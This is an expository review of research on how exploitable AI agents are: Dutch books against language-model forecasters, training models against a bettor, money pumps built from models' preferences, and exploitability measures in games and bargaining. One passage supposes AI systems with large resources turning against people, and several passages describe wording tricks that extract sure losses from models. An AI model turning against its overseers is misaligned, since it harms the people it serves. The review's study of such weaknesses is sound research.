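Training on forecasting accuracy should in principle favour coherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older theorem that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones lowers the total squared error whatever happens. But the gain is tiny when the incoherence is small. If the rain forecaster corrects both probabilities from 51% to 50%, the average squared error falls by only 0.0001. This improvement is the square of the one-point correction, while a bettor's profit is proportional to the correction. Training on squared error therefore only weakly favours removing an inconsistency that earns a bettor a cent on the dollar.

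*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasters' coherence on ten kinds of logical check with their accuracy. Its arbitrage measure assumes a market whose prices move as the bettor trades, so its values are not comparable with those of Andrews and Sarkar. Probabilities of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation score 0.01 on this measure, but 0.05 per unit staked on Andrews and Sarkar's. The threshold for a violation was 0.01. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, reached that threshold in 58% of the checks on an event and its negation and 56% of the checks on a question and its paraphrase.

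More accurate forecasters were usually more coherent, but this depended on the check. For conditional probabilities, the correlation between incoherence and forecasting error was 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For an event and its negation, it was 0.60 on the prediction-market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where better forecasters were somewhat more incoherent. Part of the overall link may arise because stronger models do better at most things.

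Most of a language model's training rewards predicting the next word and does not score forecasts. Dragonevskiy proves that a bettor can guarantee a profit against even a perfect next-word predictor. Suppose that two authors wrote equal amounts of the training text. One always asserts a certain claim and writes formally 60% of the time and casually 40% of the time. The other always denies the claim and writes formally 40% of the time and casually 60% of the time. A formal passage then has a 60% chance of coming from the author who asserts the claim, and a casual passage has a 40% chance. A perfect predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after a casual one.

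The bettor buys a ticket for 40 cents by asking casually and sells the same ticket for 60 cents by asking formally. The two tickets cancel, so the bettor keeps 20 cents, or 0.1 per unit staked, whether or not the claim is true. In general, if the prices for the two styles differ by ρ, they are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the bettor gains ρ on each pair of tickets. More data or a larger network cannot close the gap, because the predictor has already learned the text perfectly.

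One objection is that the predictor is rational, since style is evidence about who wrote the text. Dragonevskiy accepts this for text prediction but replies that a user's choice of how to phrase a question carries no information about whether the claim is true. This reply seems right if people use the answer as a probability for the claim. However, the theorem covers only the next-word objective, so later stages of training might remove the gap.

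Measurements on four small instruction-tuned models fit the theorem only loosely. When Dragonevskiy kept to one question format, the median profit was 0.024 or less per unit staked, below the 0.05 threshold set in advance for continuing. When the bets compared a Russian yes-or-no question with an English true-or-false one, the average profit was 0.15 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.02 for one with 3 billion and 0.06 for one with 7 billion. Dragonevskiy noticed this pattern only after looking at the results.

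The low profits within one format also make the larger models seem to reason better than they do. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost completely certain of nearly every answer, and a model that is certain of everything passes many coherence checks automatically.

### Training against a bettor

Any coherence in the models discussed so far was a by-product of general training. Developers could instead reward a model for coherence directly, or correct its answers afterwards. Paleka and colleagues tried correction with a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model several logically related questions, calculates the consistent prices that a bettor would use against the answers, and returns the revised forecast. Applied to GPT-4o mini, the program made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. The model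 learned nothing, because the program did the correcting. Paleka and colleagues left training for consistency to future work, and warned that a model could pass several checks by answering 50% to everything.

Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 this way. One version learned only to answer factual questions correctly. Another also received a penalty equal to the most profit a bettor could make by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats. In the first experiment, two of the four runs with the penalty failed much as Paleka and colleagues had feared. The probabilities became consistent with each other but inaccurate, either settling at 50% or becoming extreme. Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims with known answers and repeated the experiment with ten runs of each version.

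| Measure, on new questions | Before training | Facts only | Facts, accuracy penalty and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on a claim and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit on one claim in two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit on transitivity bets, absent from training (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 55% | 83% | 85% |

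The facts-only version is the most relevant to whether coherence arises unprompted. It became much more accurate, but bettors could win more from it on all three kinds of bet. The full version was slightly more accurate than the facts-only version and much harder to exploit. When Dragonevskiy removed the bettor but kept the accuracy penalty, profit on negation bets fell only to 0.118, and profit on bets across formats did not fall.

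All of these bets are hypothetical. The models stated probabilities and a program calculated what a bettor could have won, but no model lost money and learned from it. Dragonevskiy's penalty resembles a betting loss, and the finished model contains no solver. But the designer specified in the training program which claims were logically related, and the program applied the penalty whether or not anyone placed a bet. The result shows that a model can learn coherence when training explicitly rewards coherence.

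A further experiment also trained the bettor, a small network that had to divide its stakes between four real Dutch books and four decoys without being told which was which. It learned to put about 75% of its stakes on the real ones, and the model training against it became about as coherent as before. The bettor thus needed less help from the designer, though it still chose from a prepared list.

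The resistance carried over fairly well to new wording. Dragonevskiy trained a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, with the Russian for "it is not the case that" and tested it with the Russian for "it is false that". The median profit was 0.0052 with the new phrase, compared with 0.126 for a model trained only on facts. It was practically zero with the familiar phrase, so some of what the model learned was specific to the wording. Larger models were less reliable. At 7 billion parameters, one of four runs lost its accuracy on facts, although changing the strength of the penalties prevented this in a small follow-up.

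Two kinds of bet, each involving three claims, tested whether resistance learned from bets about two claims would carry over. A transitivity bet exploits a model that is confident that A is larger than B and that B is larger than C, but not that A is larger than C. A conjunction bet exploits a model whose probability for "A and B" is inconsistent with its probabilities for A and B. Dragonevskiy's theory implied that the training would not carry over to either kind.

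Transitivity nevertheless improved in all ten runs of the main experiment, though it had little room to improve, since the original model lost only 0.0036 per unit staked on transitivity bets. The original model lost far more on conjunction bets, at 0.070 per unit. In the first experiment, the loss on conjunction bets rose to 0.118 for the facts-only version and was almost unchanged, at 0.069, for the version trained against the bettor.

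## Sure-loss trades against language models' preferences

Stated probabilities can be treated as betting prices, so a computer can calculate exactly how much a bettor could win from them. Preferences don't come with prices, so researchers usually need a different test. To see whether a money pump might work on a language model, they usually offer it two options at a time and check whether its choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Some cycles will appear by chance, because models, like people, don't always give the same answer to the same question.

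### Cycles and noise

Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the lower-ranked option one time in ten. If an experimenter asks once about each pair, the three answers will form a cycle 9% of the time. If the agent answers at random, they will form a cycle 25% of the time. Experimenters therefore repeat each question to estimate how often the agent picks each option.

They also have to decide which frequencies count as intransitive. Under one standard, weak stochastic transitivity, an agent that picks A over B at least half of the time, and B over C at least half of the time, must also pick A over C at least half of the time. The mixture model instead assumes that the agent draws a transitive ranking at random before each answer. For three options, this means that the probability of picking A over B, plus that of picking B over C, minus that of picking A over C, can't exceed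 1, however one labels the options.

An agent might pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. It would fail the majority standard but satisfy the mixture model, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.8, which is below the model's limit of 1. If each rate were 90%, the sum would be 1.7 and the agent would fail both.

Noise also changes what a pumper can earn. Suppose an agent holds C, and the pumper charges $1 to swap C for B, $1 to swap B for A, and $1 to swap A for C, repeating each offer until the agent accepts. An agent with circular preferences and no errors pays $3 each time it goes around. An agent that consistently ranks A over B over C and makes no errors pays $2 to reach A, then refuses every further offer. But if it errs on one offer in ten, it will eventually pay to swap A for C, and can then buy the same improvements again. A full circle takes an average of 1/0.9 + 1/0.9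 + 1/0.1 offers, or about 12.2, so the agent pays about 25 cents per offer.

| Agent | Pumper's average long-run take per 100 offers |
|---|---|
| Consistent ranking, no errors | $0 (after $2 for the improvements) |
| Consistent ranking, wrong 10% of the time | about $25 |
| Answers at random | $50 |
| Circular preferences, wrong 10% of the time | $90 |
| Circular preferences, no errors | $100 |

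The agent that answers at random satisfies both standards of transitivity, yet it loses twice as much as the agent that follows a ranking with occasional errors. A model can therefore pass a transitivity test and still be easy to exploit with a money pump.

The reverse is also possible, because these figures assume that the agent treats a $1 offer like a free choice. In most experiments, the model makes free choices in separate sessions. A model whose choices are circular there might refuse to pay for any swap, or might notice that it is about to buy back something it has just given up. Circular choices are a reason to suspect that a money pump would work, but testing this requires offering the model the actual trades.

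### Ten versions of Llama

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with gambles that psychologists had already used on people. Five were base models, trained only to predict text, and five were the corresponding versions tuned for chat or instructions.

One set of gambles comes from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. It runs in even steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The odds of neighbouring gambles are hard to tell apart, so a person may choose the larger prize each time. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles is obvious, so the same person may prefer the smaller prize when comparing those two, which would make their choices circular.

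Each model chose between every pair of gambles in five such sets. The researchers varied the order of the two gambles, used six formats for the numbers and repeated each question with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all. They tested each combination of model, gamble set and format against both standards of transitivity, and counted a violation when an unrestricted alternative explained the answers at least three times as well as the standard did.

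Only 11 of the 600 tests found a violation, ten of them against the mixture model and one against the majority standard. All 11 involved chat or instruction-tuned versions, and seven came from a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The prompt's format also mattered, since six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

Song and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a possible cause of the chat models' less coherent preferences, but their method may make the base models look more coherent than they are. They pooled the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked whichever gamble came first would seem to choose each gamble half of the time. It would satisfy both standards without preferring either gamble. A tuned model with definite preferences has more opportunity to fail. The researchers also limited each answer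 to a single token, which prevented the models from working out the expected winnings first.

### Larger models, fewer cycles

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open and five proprietary models on much more varied options. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid causing global devastation. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, presented in both orders, and estimated how often it would choose one over the other.

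From these frequencies they calculated how likely the preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were to form a cycle. The probability fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% for random answers. The larger models were also more decisive, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. This function gives every outcome an average utility and some random variation, so the model usually, but not always, chooses the outcome with the higher average.

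In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. Under expected utility theory, the two are equal, so a 50% chance of $100 has half the utility of a certain $100 if getting nothing has zero utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

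None of these models had a built-in utility function, so general training evidently produced a good deal of order in their preferences. It is less clear that experience of losing contributed. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models have similar preferences because their pretraining data are similar. People consistently describe an asteroid strike as worse than receiving a kayak, and a model can learn that ranking from their writing without ever making a trade.

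### Preferences that become more human

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, seem to find the opposite. They tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 on 16 questions from the psychology of human error, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. Each model answered every question 100 times.

One pair of scenarios shows how a preference can depend on wording. In one, the model has been given $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, it has been given $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both, the model ends up with $1,500 if it takes the certain option, or has an equal chance of $1,000 and $2,000 if it gambles. Most people take the certain option when choosing between gains and gamble when choosing between losses. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini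 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B always took the certain option.

Someone who controls the wording could turn this into a money pump. They could describe the options as losses and charge a fee to exchange the certain amount for the gamble, then describe them as gains and charge another fee to change back. Bini and colleagues didn't charge fees, so we don't know whether the models would have paid.

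Across the six preference questions, the large models of the newer generation were 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to give the rational answer, and 27 points more likely to give the typical human one. On belief questions, however, they were 41 points more likely to answer rationally. Results varied widely between questions, and six preference questions are a small sample. The newer generation here includes models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the trend may not have continued since.

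All four of the large newer models showed ambiguity aversion in every answer, preferring bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. A person with this preference might bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins, even though the unknown urn can't be unfavourable to both colours. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that, under very general conditions, an agent with such preferences is vulnerable to a money pump. If they are right, the models had an exploitable preference that a search for cyclic preferences among fixed outcomes would miss.

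Bini and colleagues also tried giving the models an explicit decision theory. Telling them to act as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only four percentage points. On the three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no further improvement. Summarizing common human mistakes and warning the models to avoid them reduced the share of rational answers by 29 points.

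### Why the findings seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement between the studies arises because they measured different things. None of the six preference questions tested transitivity. A model could rank 500 outcomes without a cycle and still change its choice when someone describes the same money as a loss instead of a gain.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and various amounts delayed by up to five years. The choices of more capable models fitted a hyperbolic discount curve more closely, as people's choices tend to. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 13 months to $100 in 12, but a year later prefer the $100 immediately to the $110 in a month. An exploiter could charge them to swap the $100 for the $110 now, then charge them again to swap back in a year. In Bini and colleagues' questions, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always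 showed the human pattern, Llama 3 70B showed it 93% of the time, and GPT-4 never did.

Consistency also depends on the options. It is easy with outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid, but the psychologists designed their gambles to make it hard. A model's preferences may rarely form circles on average but still form them reliably for a few sets of options, and an exploiter needs only one such set. Likewise, a model may value gambles close to their expected utilities on average and still make predictable mistakes on particular questions.

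Researchers still disagree about how coherent large models are. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) considers the strength of the result in *Utility Engineering* contested and cites later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar that found substantial incoherence.

### Testing choices against axioms

Andrews proposes a more systematic approach based on representation theorems, which prove that an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could explain them. De Finetti's theorem covers probabilities, and a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat covers purchases.

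Suppose a shopper has $10 a week. In the first week apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and the shopper buys two apples and four bananas. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper buys four apples and two bananas. Each week, the other basket would have cost $8. The shopper therefore preferred the first basket to the second plus $2, and later preferred the second to the first plus $2. If those preferences persist, a trader can collect up to $4 by swapping the baskets and swapping them back. No utility function that values money and fruit consistently can explain both purchases.

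A standard index of such waste, the critical cost efficiency index, is normally 1 when choices are consistent, and here it is 0.8. Chen and colleagues (2023), whose work Andrews reviews, gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four kinds of problem. Its index averaged more than 0.997 in each, higher than people's in comparable experiments. But each problem had only two goods and relatively few budgets, which limited the opportunities for inconsistency. According to the same review, Wen (2025) found that giving models a role such as "economist" made their choices considerably less consistent. *Revealed Rationality* also covers tests of moral choices. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) tested about forty models and found that at least one from each provider behaved as if it had approximately stable moral principles.

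Explicit reasoning seems to help models choose consistently. Tak and colleagues (2026), also in the review, found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility theory, but far fewer in models that reasoned more before answering. More reasoning might explain it if newer models do better than the single-token Llama answers suggest, although a model that reasons its way to a consistent choice may be applying a decision theory it has read about.

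A model can also have coherent probabilities and coherent preferences without combining them properly. Andrews cites work by Yamin and colleagues (2026) in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. This also affects the sure-loss bets, because a bettor makes money only if the model will bet at the odds it states. Echenique and Saito proved in 2015 which investment choices fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function, but Andrews found no application of their test to language models.

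Andrews suggests penalizing violations of the axioms during training. A computer can generate the problems and check the answers, so nobody needs to label the correct choice. Like the penalty for incoherent probabilities, this would teach coherence directly instead of waiting for it to emerge from losses. A model that passed every test could still be exploitable, and it could also have terrible goals, as Andrews stresses.

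There is some evidence that training on outcomes alone can make a model's beliefs more coherent. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) reduced a model's arbitrage violations by rewarding its forecasting results, although the reward did not target those violations. The review describes no similar experiment on preferences.

### Does next-word prediction rule out coherence?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of scaling will make language models ideally rational. A model's answer to "A or B?" depends on how likely each word is to come next, whereas an agent should choose an action based on its value.

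To show how this produces a circle, Goldstein imagines a model that divides its probability among four rankings:

- A, B, C: 40%
- B, C, A: 20%
- C, A, B: 20%
- C, B, A: 20%

Combining the rankings can produce a cycle, as majority voting can. Suppose the rankings that put A above B have 60% of the probability, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives the likelier answer will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time, even though each ranking is consistent. An expected-utility maximiser unsure which outcomes would follow would instead average their values, which always produces a consistent ranking because each average is a single number.

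Chatbots usually choose at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein considers this even worse, because any two different rankings can then produce a circle. But choosing at random doesn't necessarily lose more money. In the $1 swaps described earlier, this model would pay $60 per 100 offers if it chose at random and $100 if it always gave the likelier answer.

The argument works only for a particular kind of uncertainty. If the model gave 40% to the ranking A, B, C, 30% to A, C, B and 30% to B, A, C, the majority preferences would not form a circle. Goldstein replies that a model with enough uncertainty will produce a circle for *some* three options. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how common the circles are or how much money anyone could make from them.

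Goldstein considers three responses, the most promising of which is that a model can be coherent within one conversation. It has access to its earlier choices, so after picking A over B and B over C, it can stick with A over C. He compares such a model to a resolute chooser and suggests that each conversation may amount to a separate agent. An exploiter could still profit by spreading the three swaps over separate conversations with, for example, a shopping assistant that always uses the same bank account.

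A model might also have coherent beliefs and desires that its answers don't reveal. Goldstein replies that such hidden states would not guide action as beliefs and desires do, because the system still selects its words by probability. Mazeika and colleagues could, however, predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. Their result shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose.

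The circle would also disappear if the model's probabilities changed so that it was nearly certain of one ranking. Or the model could keep its final answers consistent by giving up consistency between the probabilities it assigns to related questions. Goldstein thinks training works against both changes, because the training text contains many conflicting opinions and a good predictor has to reflect them.

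Like Dragonevskiy's theorem about probabilities, this reply is strongest against a pure next-word predictor and weakest against models that developers have trained further. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers rather than likely ones, and can concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer. Goldstein considers fine-tuning irrelevant because the finished model still outputs probabilities over words, but a model that puts 99.9% probability on the choices that fit a consistent ranking will rarely choose in a circle. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and less circular, as one would expect if concentrating probability reduces circular choices.

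Goldstein also suggests that if AI systems with access to large resources turned against people, people could use money pumps to take those resources away. He adds that short conversations might be safer, since a long one gives a model time to settle on stable preferences. But criminals could use the same pumps against an obedient system.

### From circles to actual losses

Andrews credits Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) with showing that intransitive preferences in language models are directly exploitable. They constructed money pumps from such preferences and Dutch books from incoherent probabilities. They also repaired the models' answers by post-processing them, so, as with ArbitrageForecaster, the models themselves learned nothing. *Revealed Rationality* gives no figures for the losses or the improvement.

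No published experiment appears to take a language model through a whole money pump, show it its falling balance after each trade, and let it stop trading. That would test whether a model can notice its losses within a conversation, as Goldstein's first way out implies.

Economists have tested similar trades on people. Chu and Chu (1990) studied preference reversals, in which a person chooses a gamble with good odds over one with a large prize, but puts a higher price on the large-prize gamble. An experimenter can sell the person the large-prize gamble at that high price, exchange it for the good-odds gamble, and buy that one back at its lower price. The person ends up with no gamble and less money. When Chu and Chu did this for real money, their subjects stopped making the costly choices after a few rounds.

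The subjects saw their losses one after another and could connect them to the trades. A language model could do the same within one conversation, but it would not retain what it learned in the next conversation unless developers trained it on the result.

Longer experience can change people's trading too. The economist John List (2003) gave visitors to a sports-card show one of two collectibles and offered to exchange it for the other. Since the assignment was random, about half should have accepted. Professional dealers exchanged about 45% of the time, but ordinary visitors only about 23%, apparently because they valued an item more once they owned it. Visitors who traded often behaved much like the dealers. A follow-up test indicated that experience was an important cause of this, beyond any tendency of consistent people to become frequent traders. Reluctance to exchange differs from circular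 preferences in that it makes people miss good trades rather than accept bad ones. List's traders also had years of deals in which they kept the profits and bore the losses, while most of the language models in these preference tests had learned from text and human ratings of their answers.

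## How exploitability is measured in games

An agent's exploitability in a game is the average amount won by an opponent who plays the best response to the agent's policy. Measuring it means finding that best response, just as a linear program can find the largest sure profit from an agent's stated probabilities.

Suppose someone plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.2, and the loser of each round gives the winner a point. An opponent who always plays paper wins half of the rounds and loses a fifth of them, for an average gain of 0.3 points a round. An opponent who always plays rock loses an average of 0.1, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.2. Mixing the three moves can't do better than the best of them, so the player's exploitability, the most an opponent can gain on average, is 0.3. It would be zero for a player who chose each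 move with probability 1/3, and 1, the maximum, for a player who always made the same move. An opponent playing the best response knows the player's probabilities but not the next move. Similarly, in poker the opponent knows how an agent bets with each hand but not which hand the agent holds.

### The formula

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let π₁ be the agent's policy when it plays first, π₂ its policy when it plays second, and J the first player's average payoff. Rudolph and colleagues define

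exploitability = ½ × [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ].

The first term is the most that any first player can win from π₂. The second is the lowest payoff to which any second player can hold π₁. An adversary who plays each seat half of the time would win half the difference on average, and this value is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If the rock-paper-scissors player uses the same mix in both seats, the terms are 0.3 and −0.3, so half the difference is again 0.3.

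Counting both seats cancels any advantage that the rules give to one of them. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where the players can't see each other's marks, a perfect first player beats a perfect second player by an average of about 0.67 points a game. An experimenter who scores one policy by itself has to allow for this advantage, so that the loss isn't blamed on the second player's policy. Ganzfried (2026) does this in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* by taking the payoff under perfect play and subtracting what the policy earns against its worst-case opponent.

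*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used library of games, defines NashConv as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Dividing NashConv by the number of players gives exploitability. Papers don't always make this distinction, and *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum. This matters when comparing figures. For random play in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker with one public card, *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) reports an exploitability of 2.37, while *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports a NashConv of 4.74. The two results are equivalent because the game has two players.

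### Exact and local best responses

Freezing the agent's policy turns the game into a single-player problem, which a computer can solve by working backward from the end. At each decision, the computer weights every hand the agent could hold by how likely the agent was to act as it did with that hand, then picks the action with the highest average payoff.

Computing exploitability takes about 30 millionths of a second for Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute it in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for games with up to 29 billion states. But two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for any computer to visit. Many researchers therefore report other measures for large games. Reddi and colleagues list exploitability as the measure for only two of the ten games in their library, both toy versions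 of poker, and list chips per hand or win rate for the rest.

One way around the problem is a *local best response*, a shallow search for profitable deviations. Lisý and Bowling (2016) built one for poker in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. Their exploiter keeps a probability for each pair of cards the bot might hold and updates these by Bayes' rule whenever the bot acts. It then picks the action with the highest average payoff, assuming for simplicity that nobody bets again after the bot responds.

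For example, suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the exploiter can either check (bet nothing) or bet 100. If it checks, it has a 45% chance of winning the pot, so checking is worth 45 chips. If it bets, the bot folds 60% of the time. The bot calls with its stronger hands, so the exploiter wins only 30% of called hands. Betting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 56 chips, so the exploiter bets.

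The exploiter's average winnings over many hands give a lower bound on the bot's exploitability, apart from sampling error. The exploiter follows the ordinary rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than the best response would, but it may win much less. Lisý and Bowling demonstrated this with a bot that always calls. Each player starts a hand with 200 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). The best response to this bot waits for the last card, then bets everything on the better half of its hands. It wins three quarters of those bets, for an average profit of 50 big blinds a hand.

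When Lisý and Bowling limited the local best response to folding or calling, it won nothing from this bot. Adding two bet sizes raised its winnings to 34 big blinds a hand. This was still less than it could have won, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. When they allowed it to bet only in the last two betting rounds, it won 49 big blinds a hand.

The same thing happened with a much more sophisticated bot, whose designers had prepared it for only a few bet sizes. When both sides kept to those sizes, an exact best response could win 0.09 big blinds a hand, but a local best response lost 0.54. When the local best response had 56 betting options in the last two rounds, it won 2.40 big blinds a hand, over three times what a player loses by folding every hand. A researcher who had tested only those few sizes might have thought the bot was nearly unbeatable.

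*DeepStack* (2017) reports that a local best response found no weakness in the poker program of the same name and lost heavily to it under every setting. The paper concludes only that the program either is much harder to exploit than its rivals or has flaws that require a deeper search to find.

### Learned best responses

Timbers and colleagues instead trained an adversary against the frozen agent, using reinforcement learning and a search several moves ahead. This method needs no shortcuts specific to poker, but it took 150 seconds on Leduc poker, about five million times as long as the exact calculation.

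They compared it with a local best response on three simple Texas hold'em strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The table shows how much of that exploitability each method found.

| Strategy | Local best response | Learned best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 100% |
| Always call | 99% | 69% |
| Act at random | 65% | 99% |

The local method assumes that nobody bets again. This suits an opponent who only calls, but beating the random player takes planning further ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* recommends using one exploiter with the same settings for every agent in a comparison. That is fairer than using a different one for each, but the local method alone would still make the random player look considerably safer than it is.

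A learned exploiter can also fail because it never wins a game by chance and so has no successes to learn from. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against a chess program at several stages of the program's development. It beat an early version but none of the later ones, and they suspect this was the reason. The chess program was far from perfect, since it could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above level 5.

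Experimenters can check whether an exploiter is too small by training a larger one. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained exploiters against their program for Liar's Poker, a game of bluffing about hidden digits, using a separate exploiter for each seat. Exploiters with hidden layers four times as large won no more, but Dewey and colleagues still treat the result as a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

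Even an exact exploitability figure can be uninformative. A chess master who would lose to one obscure sequence of moves is as exploitable as a player who resigns every game, because a best response always beats both. For games like chess, Timbers and colleagues suggest also reporting how much training the exploiter needed.

### Why winning matches is not enough

Matches between agents are easier to run. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of ten language models played 20,000 hands of poker, with every deal played twice and the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. This makes the ranking precise, but it only measures how each model does against nine particular opponents.

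When strategies beat each other in a circle, such a ranking depends on who enters. Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives each player one number and predicts results from the differences. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that a single number can't represent a circle, and that adding near-copies of one agent can distort the ratings. Three bots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively would get equal ratings, so Elo would predict an even match between rock and paper, even though paper always wins. If eight more scissors bots joined, rock would win nine of its ten matches and paper only one. Rock would then have the highest rating, but it would be just as exploitable as before.

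According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), real games tend to have many such circles among players of middling skill, few among weak players, and fewer still among the strongest.

Match results can miss weaknesses even when players don't beat each other in a circle, because an equilibrium strategy protects a player but doesn't necessarily exploit the opponent's mistakes. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues' trained agent lost 0.72 chips a game to a near-equilibrium program, but a best response could have won about 2.39 from the agent. Slumbot and Act1, two bots from the 2016 computer poker competition, were within 0.02 big blinds a hand of each other in direct play, but the local best response won 4.0 a hand from Slumbot and 3.3 from Act1.

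Researchers can also score individual decisions. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) compared three small language models with a near-equilibrium policy in five games. The reference policy varied its action with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. With random sampling turned off, the models did not do so in 10 of them. This shows where a model is predictable, but not how much an opponent could win from it, because some departures from equilibrium don't lower the model's payoff.

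### Where equilibrium stops protecting

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. With three players, this guarantee can fail. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all three pick the same number, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise, the two players in the majority gain half a point each and the third loses a point.

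Everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1 are both equilibria, because anyone who switched alone would lose a point. But a player who chooses 0 while the other two choose 1 loses a point every round. Choosing at random is the safest option, but it still loses half a point a round on average against two opponents who always match each other.

Researchers can extend the formula to more players by taking either the largest gain any one player could make by switching alone, or the sum of every player's gain from doing so. Ganzfried uses the first as the main measure and the second as an easier target for optimisation. Both are zero when everyone chooses 0, so neither would reflect the danger from the other two players. Dewey and colleagues' three-player games have a similar limitation because each exploiter faced two copies of the frozen program. The results show what one adversary could win,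 but not what two could win together.

Agents trained in self-play can do badly with new partners even in two-player games, if the players' interests partly coincide. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a game in which both players get a point if they choose the same letter, and nothing otherwise. An agent that learned to choose *a* in self-play and one that learned to choose *b* each did perfectly in training, but they score zero when paired.

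MacQueen and Wright measure this by *vulnerability*, an agent's payoff in training minus its lowest payoff against a specified set of new opponents. In this example, vulnerability is one point if the set includes players who choose the other letter. They prove that vulnerability stays low in games that nearly break down into two-player zero-sum contests, if an equilibrium of the whole game is close to an equilibrium of each contest. This may help explain why self-play has worked well in multiplayer poker.

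### What bargaining studies measure instead

Bargaining is not zero-sum, because both sides lose if they fail to agree. A buyer does the most harm to a competent seller by refusing to trade, which leaves both skilled and pliable sellers with nothing. A buyer who seeks the best price is a more realistic adversary, but testing only against such a buyer rewards stubbornness. If a seller rigidly demands almost the whole surplus, the buyer's best response is to pay, so the seller scores very well, even though it would never reach a deal with an equally rigid buyer.

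Bargaining studies usually report the share of the surplus that an agent captures. If the seller will accept no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100, the surplus is $40, and a price of $70 gives the seller 25% of it. A price of $55 gives the seller −12.5%, which is a loss. Experimenters can calculate this share because they assign both limits.

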